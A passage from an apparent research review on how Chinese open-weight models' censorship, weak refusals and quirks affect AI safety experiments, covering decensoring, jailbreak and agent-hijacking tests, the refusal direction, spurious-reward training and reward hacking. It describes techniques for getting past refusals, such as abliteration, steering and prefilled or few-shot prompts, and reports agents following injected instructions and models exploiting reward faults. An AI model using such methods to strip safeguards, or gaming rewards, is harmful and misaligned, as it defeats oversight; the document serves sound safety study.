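Censorship is unlikely to affect a study of how a model adds numbers, copies a word from earlier in a sentence or corrects a mistake in a proof. Such work rarely involves politics, and Naseh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can learn to censor a subject without losing much mathematical ability. Programming may be an exception if political words in a prompt can make a model write less secure code, which is a question about backdoors.

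Base models don't go through the post-training that seems to produce most of the censorship, but they may still be censored to some extent. The Chinese standard also requires developers to filter illegal content out of their training data. The filtering can't have been complete, since Qwen3 still contains many of the facts it tends not to state. But a researcher who needs a base model that is balanced on Chinese politics can't assume that Qwen's is.

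### Removing the censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a decensored version of R1 called R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further on those prompts. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

But R1 1776's answers were not always accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared them with answers from the original R1. They got the original to reason by starting its trace with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating this where necessary, and it fully answered 97.9% of the prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer as more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

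Rager and colleagues also found that the 70B version of R1 1776 discussed the political subjects they tested at its usual precision, but refused to discuss ten groups of them after they compressed its weights to 8 bits. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was offering the compressed one through its online service. It fixed the problem in April 2025. University groups often compress weights to fit them on a single processor, so they should check for censorship after compression.

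Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Cyberey and Evans compared prompts that led R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to skip its reasoning with prompts that didn't, and calculated a direction v in the model's activations that separated them. For an activation h, they used

h′ = h − proj_v(h) + λv*,

where proj_v(h) is the part of h that lies along v, and v* is v scaled to a suitable length. The formula first removes the existing signal and then adds a new one. A positive λ makes the model skip its reasoning more often, and a negative one makes it reason. In one example about Taiwan's independence, the ordinary model repeated the official position. With λ at −0.5 it described the issue as complex, and at −1.5 it called Taiwan an independent nation. The last answer isn't necessarily the model's "real" view, since the steering produced it too.

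People also publish "abliterated" models, which have had a direction associated with refusal removed from their weights. This usually removes refusals of harmful requests as well as political ones, which makes the models unsuitable for many safety studies. Any decensored version is a different model, so a researcher who switches to one should repeat the control experiments. If the study has nothing to do with politics, it is simpler to leave political prompts out.

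### Censored models as a test bed

Censorship helps safety research in one way, by providing models that conceal information without researchers having trained them to. Model organisms can be unrealistically easy to investigate, as Minder and colleagues' experiments with narrow fine-tuning showed. Casademunt and colleagues chose Chinese models for this reason.

The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the final test. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how Qwen handles an average political question. The researchers avoided questions that the model always refused, because those would have become too easy once its refusals were removed.

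Some of the most effective methods were simple. In one, the group removed the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" had given a censored answer and an "Unbiased AI" was about to give a better one. In another, the group put 16 questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Unrelated chat examples helped too, so this method may work partly by weakening the effect of the censorship training. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the falsehoods.

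Detecting the falsehoods was easier. When the group showed a Qwen model its own answer and said that another model had written it, Qwen judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Probes took less compute and also worked fairly well, although the group had trained them only to distinguish requests for accurate information from requests for false information. This is encouraging for lie detection, but political censorship may be an easy case. The facts are widely known, and nothing suggests that the developers trained these models to hide their knowledge from investigators. A model concealing a plan of its own might be much harder to question.

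### Western models have slants too

American models are not a neutral standard. Casademunt and colleagues took their facts from GPT-4.1-mini and had Google's Gemini check them. This is reasonable for well-documented events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown, but less so for disputed questions of sovereignty. Rager and colleagues cite Maarten Buyl and others, who argue that language models in general reflect the ideology of their creators.

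The design of the studies can also hide Western restrictions. Naseh and colleagues define "local" censorship as what R1 refuses and their American reference models do not, so subjects that the American models avoid are excluded before the test. Finding those subjects would require using Chinese models as the reference.

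## How does weak refusal training affect safety experiments?

Many safety experiments measure how an attack, a defence or further training changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, so the result depends partly on how often the model refused at the start. If it rarely refused, an attack has few refusals to remove and a defence has many harmful answers to prevent. The attack can then look weaker, and the defence stronger, than on a model that refused more often. Tests in 2025 found that it was especially easy to get harmful answers from DeepSeek's models. By 2026 the results varied so much between Chinese developers, and between chat and agent tasks, that a model's country of origin was a poor guide to how often it would refuse.

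### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania took 50 random requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's refusals. It succeeded against DeepSeek's R1 all 50 times. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for four other Western models. The 96% was for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. That is only two fewer successes than against R1. The test didn't measure how often R1 answers a harmful request without a jailbreak.

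CAISI found a much wider gap that September when it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which NIST calls the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an AI agent from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on American frontier models. TechRepublic notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the DeepSeek results don't depend on any filters in the company's online service.

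*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of R1 and V3 by the telecoms company China Unicom, using Chinese questions based on the TC260 standard. The percentages imply a set of about 460 questions. R1 refused 67.6% and V3 59.8%, compared with 77.7% for Qwen1.5-32B, the best of the older Chinese models in the comparison. But R1 gave no harmful answers and V3 gave them only 0.43% of the time, because a model can answer a risky question without saying anything harmful. R1 refused 94% of the questions about violations of official values, more than any other model, but only 32% of those about discrimination.

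### Does the pattern still hold?

Four later tests show how much Chinese models differ from one another. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, describes one by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance tools. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) used safety questions in Chinese. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a Korean model, used adversarial prompts in Korean. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces an open model from outside China, gave each model malicious tasks to carry out as an agent.

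| Test | Measure | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI, about 300 prompts per model | Safe responses | MiniMax M2 over 99%, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp 94%, Kimi K2 81% | Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.5 over 99% |
| 9,415 questions in Chinese | Unsafe answers | Kimi K2.5 28.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 23.6%, MiniMax-M2.5 12.9% | None |
| 224 adversarial prompts in Korean | Successful attacks, reasoning off | GLM-5.1 66.1%, Qwen3.5 21.9% | A.X K2 12.1% |
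| 194 malicious agent tasks | Full refusals | GLM-5.2 71.6%, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8% | K2-Horizon 58.2% |

MiniMax M2 did as well as the American models in Holistic AI's test, although some prompts were neutral, which probably raised every score. In the Chinese test, Kimi K2.5 refused roughly 30% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 12%, yet Kimi gave more unsafe answers. A researcher who measured safety by refusals would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

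How a researcher runs a model can matter as much as which model it is. When the Korean team turned reasoning on, the success rate of attacks fell to 40.6% for GLM-5.1, barely changed for Qwen3.5 and rose to 33.9% for A.X K2. K2-Horizon scored 97.6% for refusing plainly harmful requests in chat but fully refused only 58.2% of the malicious agent tasks, one task fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, K2-Horizon isn't an independent comparison with the Chinese models, because its developers fine-tuned it largely on data generated by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

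CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar difference between requests and actions. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even with public jailbreaks, and no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused in ten agent tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without added filters but left the American models' filters on, so the comparison shows what a user could get from each model, not how firmly each model refuses without filters.

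CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks and in ten attempts to attack a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. This doesn't show that Kimi K3 refuses less than American models, because they tested the American models with their filters off.

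In some settings, Chinese models refuse more than American ones. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, gives refusal scores of 94.7% to 99.7% for Chinese models and 39.5% to 50.4% for American ones. Some categories were specific to a region, so the American developers may have had little reason to train for them. But on adversarial prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 100%, Claude scored 90.2%, and several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

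DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case of a model whose refusals depend on the prompt. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, found that it refused every direct harmful request through DeepSeek's online service, but that its safeguards failed at least 98% of the time under manipulation. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model always refuses or that it almost never does, depending on the prompts used.

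The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and Western models may also be narrowing. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that a newer Qwen model refused more often than its predecessor, while newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than theirs.

Most of these tests used models too large for a university group to retrain. *CSSBench* (2026) tested small models on harmful Chinese prompts written to get past safeguards, and found that they gave unsafe answers to 31–39% of the prompts. Qwen3-8B had the best balance between unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, so a Chinese model of this size is not necessarily a weak choice.

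A model that behaves safely in chat may still act unsafely when it controls a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as an instruction to put away a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the unsafe action in 2% of cases in chat and 80% when it controlled a simulated robot arm. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10%. But the three open-weight models were all Chinese and the three closed ones all American, so the experiment can't show whether the difference between the groups comes from the country, the release type or something else. It also tests whether a model notices a danger and acts on it, which is not quite the same as refusing a harmful request.

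### The headroom problem

Headroom is how much a measurement can still change. Suppose a model refuses a share R of harmful requests and complies with the rest, 1 − R. An attack that removes a share f of the refusals raises compliance by fR. A defence that prevents a share g of the harmful answers lowers compliance by g(1 − R). The table shows the results when f and g are both one half.

| Refusal rate at the start | Compliance at the start | Compliance after the attack | Compliance after the defence |
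|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 52.5% (up 47.5 points) | 2.5% (down 2.5 points) |
| 40% | 60% | 80% (up 20 points) | 30% (down 30 points) |

The attack removes the same share of refusals from both models, but in percentage points it looks more than twice as strong on the first. The defence looks twelve times as strong on the second. A group that tested the attack and the defence on a model with weak refusals could conclude that attacks are a modest problem and that its defence works very well.

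Headroom also affects whether a study can detect a defence's effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 900 prompts in each condition for the first model but only about 40 for the second. A test with 50 prompts, like Cisco's, would probably miss the effect on the first model. This gives researchers a practical reason to test defences on models that often comply, but the size of the improvement won't carry over to a model that already refuses almost everything.

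Reporting the share of refusals removed would give 50% for both models in the example. But real models may lose different shares. A model that refuses only 40% of requests may be refusing just the most blatant ones, and those refusals could be hard to remove. Or its refusal training may be shallow and easy to undo. Researchers can't separate these possibilities from headroom using overall refusal rates alone.

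*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) shows this difficulty in a Western model. It measured how refusal rates changed depending on which parts of a prompt were in Spanish or Chinese. The largest effect, 13.7 percentage points, was in a Mistral model, which also had the lowest refusal rate in English. The paper reports only that the two occurred together, because a comparison of four models is too small to establish that one caused the other.

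### When fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning a model can make it refuse less, even when the training data are harmless. Researchers measure this by comparing refusals before and after training, so they need a model that refuses often to begin with. Some of the most convenient Chinese models rarely refuse. When Cyberey and Evans tested R1's distilled versions on 513 harmful prompts, the 1.5B model refused only 6.6% and the 32B model only about a quarter. Even if further training removed all of the 1.5B model's refusals, its refusal rate would fall by less than seven points, and a researcher might report that the training did little damage.

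*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* scores harmfulness on a scale that puts refusals in the lowest category, as many such scales do. The average score can therefore rise after fine-tuning because the model refuses less, because its answers have become more harmful, or both. In a model that seldom refused before fine-tuning, a rise would mostly reflect more harmful answers. Such a model is a poor choice for studying lost refusals but a reasonable one for studying changes in the answers themselves, as research on emergent misalignment does.

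### The refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses. Researchers can estimate this direction, r, in the same way as a persona vector, by subtracting the model's average activations when it complies from those when it refuses. Removing the part of the activations that lies along r stops the model from refusing, and adding r makes it refuse. A direction that merely correlates with refusal may have no effect, so Arditi's group chose its direction by checking that removing it changed the model's behaviour, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains.

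*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet steering along any of them produced about the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

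A low starting refusal rate also limits how large an effect these experiments can show. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from the American model OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score for moral judgement hardly changed. Eliminating every refusal therefore lowered the rate by only 25 points, whereas it would have lowered it by 95 points on a model that refused 95% of the same requests. The example also shows that low refusal rates are not confined to Chinese models.

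Weak refusal training can make r less reliable because it leaves fewer refused requests to average. With the 1.5B distilled model, a researcher who used Cyberey and Evans's harmful prompts would have only about 34 refused requests. If those were mostly the bluntest requests, r might partly represent bluntness. If some were political, r might also partly represent political content.

The trigger for refusal may also differ between model families. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs and found that refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, not on the broader information the model used for moral judgement. In Llama, refusal seemed to draw on that broader information. The Qwen result was unclear with the available sample. OpenAI's gpt-oss resembled OLMo, but its reasoning trace could change the decision in either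 direction. Only the OLMo experiment was a full causal test, so the differences between families are tentative.

### Why weak refusals can be useful

Refusals get in the way of some experiments. A group testing whether a model can attack a computer network learns little if the model refuses. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could get American models with their filters turned off, but most university groups can't. Those groups can test Kimi K3 without special access because it attempts the tasks anyway. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts.

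Refusals can also interfere with research on character traits. To extract an "evil" persona vector, researchers need the model to play a malicious character. If it refused, the vector could represent refusal as much as malice. Models that refuse less may give cleaner examples, which need less filtering.

Less refusal training may also leave a model closer to its base model. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions used for moral judgement formed during pretraining and largely survived post-training. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model, so post-training seems to have created most of it. A researcher studying what a model learned in pretraining could reasonably want one with as little refusal training as possible.

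But a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is close to its base. R1's post-training, for example, changed its behaviour in many ways unrelated to refusal. If the experiment doesn't require the model to follow instructions, a released base model is a better choice. If it does, OLMo's intermediate checkpoints let a researcher choose how much post-training to include.

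## Do results found on Qwen hold for other models?

Several well-known results from reinforcement learning on Qwen did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Researchers have compared model families less often in safety experiments, where some effects appear in every family tested and others shrink or disappear outside Qwen.

### Training with useless rewards

The clearest case comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. They replaced the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with rewards that contained less and less information about the correct answer. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

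| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Format | Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 points |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 points |

The wrong answers in the fourth row were plausible ones. The group took the model's majority answers, kept the questions on which the majority was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating the mistake. The coin-toss rewards carried no information about which answers were right, yet they produced a gain almost three-quarters as large as correct rewards did. The exact odds hardly mattered, since the model still eventually gained 15 to 20 points when the group gave a reward 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time.

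The same rewards did little for other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from correct and majority-vote rewards, but random and incorrect rewards left the performance of Llama models about the same or made it worse.

Shao and colleagues then tried two methods that other groups had recently proposed. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed on other models. A new reward tested only on Qwen2.5-Math is therefore likely to produce an improvement whether or not it is any good.

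### The explanation from existing habits

Shao and colleagues think that the training brought out something Qwen had already learned. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It made up the program's output as well, often accurately. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

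With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. It rose more slowly with random rewards but eventually reached 95.6%. On average, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from questions on which it had switched from ordinary language to code. With correct rewards, the use of code rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests it was learning more than just to use code.

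The group also tested this explanation by making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points without any training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. Even within Qwen, the habit of using code helped only the mathematical models. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, lost 19.4 points. It already used code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it, and almost all of its gains from training came from abandoning code.

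But code can't be the whole explanation. When the group withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for incorrect answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits, according to Shao and colleagues, because of the clipping in GRPO's formula. GRPO compares each reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should otherwise push an answer up as often as down. Suppose ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and its advantage A is equally likely to be positive or negative. While ρ stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the pushes cancel. Above 1 + ε, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the token's probability tends to fall back. Below 1 − ε, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the probability tends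 to rise again.

With ε = 0.2, a token that already has a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the limit and is only ever corrected upward. A token at 0.5, by contrast, is held between 0.4 and 0.6. Over many steps, this difference would favor whatever the model was already likely to write. In its revised abstract of February 2026, the group gives this effect as the main explanation.

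### The explanation from memorised questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. This is called contamination, and it can easily happen because copies of MATH-500 and similar benchmarks are on the internet, often with solutions, where developers can collect them with the rest of their training data.

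To check for it, the group gave each model only the beginning of a question. One prompt read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it. The table shows how often two models exactly reproduced the remaining 40% of a question when given the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
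| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It probably remembered these answers rather than working them out, since the missing part often contains the numbers. The sharp drop on the two newer tests also suggests memorization.

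The group then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each a random sequence of up to 20 operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. Because the answers had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding the opposite of correctness quickly ruined the model.

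Some of Qwen's apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from overcoming a poorly suited prompt, rather than from learning mathematics or recalling answers. When a prompt lowers the starting score, almost any intervention can look effective. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the original model did much better without the official chat format, and that training with useless rewards largely brought it up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

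Contamination explains why the gains were large on old tests and small on new ones. In Shao and colleagues' results for AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data were collected, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The code habit better explains why one sentence about Python helped one model and harmed others. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have learned both the questions and code-based solutions from the same web pages.

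### What later work found

Later experiments strengthened the case for contamination but also showed that useless rewards can raise scores without it. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with useless rewards, then copied its activations into the original model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the newly correct answers. Layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger the recall of a stored answer. Scaling particular neurons there raised or lowered the model's score on contaminated questions. They found no such mechanism in Llama. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5, so moving to a newer Qwen doesn't solve the problem.

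*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the incorrect-reward experiment were right, usually because the question had several valid answers or the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9 points below one trained on correct answers and no better than one rewarded only for format. This explains much of the effect of incorrect rewards, but not the effect of rewards assigned by coin toss. They also tested "random annotations", which made the model worse, but these were random numbers used as the correct answers, so the model almost never earned a reward.

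Other groups found gains from random rewards on uncontaminated tests. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic tasks that neither model could complete from memory. The table includes two of these tasks. Given several attempts, both models could often apply a newly defined operation but could rarely solve a cipher. The last three columns show the change in points after training.

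| Task | Model | Score before | Correct | Random | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 40.8% | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 32.5% | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 |
| New operation | Qwen | 27.2% | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 |
| New operation | Llama | 60.4% | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Cipher | Qwen | 4.8% | +15.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Cipher | Llama | 8.4% | +3.2 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

On this evidence, useless rewards help when the model can already do the task but doesn't do it reliably. In those cases, Llama benefits too, though less than Qwen.

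Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, likewise attribute the gains to a model's strength, but dispute that clipping explains them. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and the model often improved without it. Shao and colleagues had turned clipping off in three ways and seen no comparable improvement in 650 steps, but they also reported that performance without clipping could rise or fall by chance. A few runs from either group therefore can't settle whether clipping explains the gains.

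Chen and colleagues' own theory is also incomplete. They calculate that when n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by an average of n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss is smaller for a strong model, but it equals the advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so the average push towards correct answers is zero. The theory can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why strong models improve.

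*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative later experiment, which trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, on freshly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, rewarding correct answers raised the average score by 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. Most of that increase came from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%.

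The group then trained both checkpoints on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more on average, so the difference came from the model, not from lucky rewards. But the effect was erratic. Across 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This fits fairly well with Wu, Zhang and colleagues' observation that random rewards gave unstable results on clean arithmetic.

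Random rewards can therefore improve a model other than Qwen on questions it hasn't memorised. The effect depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began, and Qwen2.5-Math had learned an unusual amount of mathematics, including part of the test. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of this research, still calls the explanation an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

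### Why Qwen improved where Llama stalled

Model families can also respond differently to correct rewards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

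"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" found that, before reinforcement learning started, Qwen checked its results, backtracked from failed attempts, set smaller goals, and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, so there was less for it to strengthen in Llama.

To test this, the group had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of the habits and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded the original Qwen's performance. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they contained the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text did not help. Further pretraining on web pages selected for these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

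A modest amount of text was enough to remove the difference, so it is risky to describe such a difference as a property of an architecture or a company. The difference also affects how researchers should interpret self-correction in reasoning traces, because an experiment on Qwen might appear to show that reinforcement learning creates backtracking when much of that behavior was present beforehand.

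### Are the families independent?

Repeating an experiment on several model families is most informative when they don't share the feature that caused the result. Distillation can spread such a feature between families. Chen and colleagues showed that random rewards also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. This Llama-based model, however, had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. The result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's weights, but it is weak evidence about Llama as Meta released it, which got worse in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

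American developers say that Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the same accusation in a joint report. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect these outputs on a large scale, and concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. The committees aren't neutral, since they also recommend building an American alternative and penalising this kind of copying.

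According to Gibney (2025), DeepSeek has denied part of this, telling the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Its check with Qwen2-Math-7B showed that reinforcement learning can work without o1's outputs, but did not show what went into DeepSeek's own models. The denial also doesn't cover other Chinese companies.

If the accusation is even partly true, some agreement between American and Chinese models could come from a shared origin. Suppose researchers find that GPT-4o and Qwen both become misaligned after the same fine-tuning. If Qwen learned how a helpful assistant behaves from GPT's answers, the second result adds less evidence that the finding holds for language models in general. The shared origin would also make Qwen a better stand-in for a closed GPT model, which is how several of the safety studies use it.

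Nobody outside the companies can measure how much this matters, because neither the Chinese developers nor most American ones publish their training data. Distillation also doesn't transfer everything, as CTGT's test of DeepSeek's censorship showed. Models can also resemble each other simply because their developers collected the same web pages. When given the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, even Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of the questions exactly.

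Models with different names can also share an origin. The House committees point out that people can download a model, adapt it and release it under another name without saying where it came from. Most new derivatives with a declared parent now come from Qwen, so two apparently different models in a study may both be derived from Qwen.

### What happens to safety results

A few safety experiments have used the same method on several families. The table compares the main ones.

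| Experiment | Clear effect | Weak or no effect | Outcome across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment after harmful advice | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | None of the three | Held |
| Misalignment after insecure code | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B | Most smaller Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models | Vanished in most models |
| Persona vectors | Qwen, Llama, OLMo, Apertus | None of the four | Held |
| Traits passed on through numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 8B | Shrank or nearly vanished |
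| Reward hacking | Small Qwen models | Llama-3.1-8B | Vanished |

The last row comes from an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit faults in its reward even after the researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did. This doesn't necessarily make Llama safer. *Checking the Checkers* also notes that a model can't exploit a fault if it is too weak to produce the answer that triggers it. As with Countdown, the models could differ in ability rather than in their tendency to exploit faults.

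In the insecure-code experiment, results varied considerably within model families. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in Qwen3-235B, but the gaps between the secure and insecure copies of Qwen3-4B were only −0.28 and 0.28 points. Size can't account for all of this variation. Llama-3.1-70B had gaps of 0.99 and 2.06, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is the same size, had gaps of 0.33 and −0.37. A researcher who tested one Qwen and one Llama model could have found Qwen more susceptible, less susceptible or about the same, depending on which two they picked.

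This evidence is thin because most comparisons include only one or two models from each family, and often only one or two training runs per model. Subliminal learning comes closest to the case of the useless rewards, since the effect was strong in Qwen but weak in other open models. However, the original demonstration also used GPT-4.1, so the effect can't be unique to Qwen. Safety research has no clearer example of a Qwen-specific result, but this is only mildly reassuring because so few safety results have been tested as thoroughly as Shao and colleagues tested those in mathematics.

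Even a carefully planned comparison may not isolate the effect of model family. Domingues and colleagues chose their main models by a rule fixed in advance, taking the newest suitable release between 4 and 70 billion weights from each of four families. The rule excluded models that use only some of their weights for each token. It selected a 27-billion-weight Qwen model from August 2026 and a 70-billion-weight Llama model from December 2024. Any difference in their results could come from the family, the size, or the 20 months between releases.

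## How can a study guard against the peculiarities of one model family?

The main safeguard is to repeat the experiment on other model families. The number needed depends on the study's claims. Researchers can also address known confounds with some precautions that take less work.

### Matching the model to the claim

One model is enough to show that something can happen. If a Qwen model picks up a new favourite animal from training on number sequences, then traits can pass through numbers, even if Llama models don't show the same effect. One family is also enough to support a claim about that family, but a claim about language models in general requires testing a sample of them. Some claims also require a particular kind of model. For example, a study of how models lose their refusals needs a model that refuses often to begin with.

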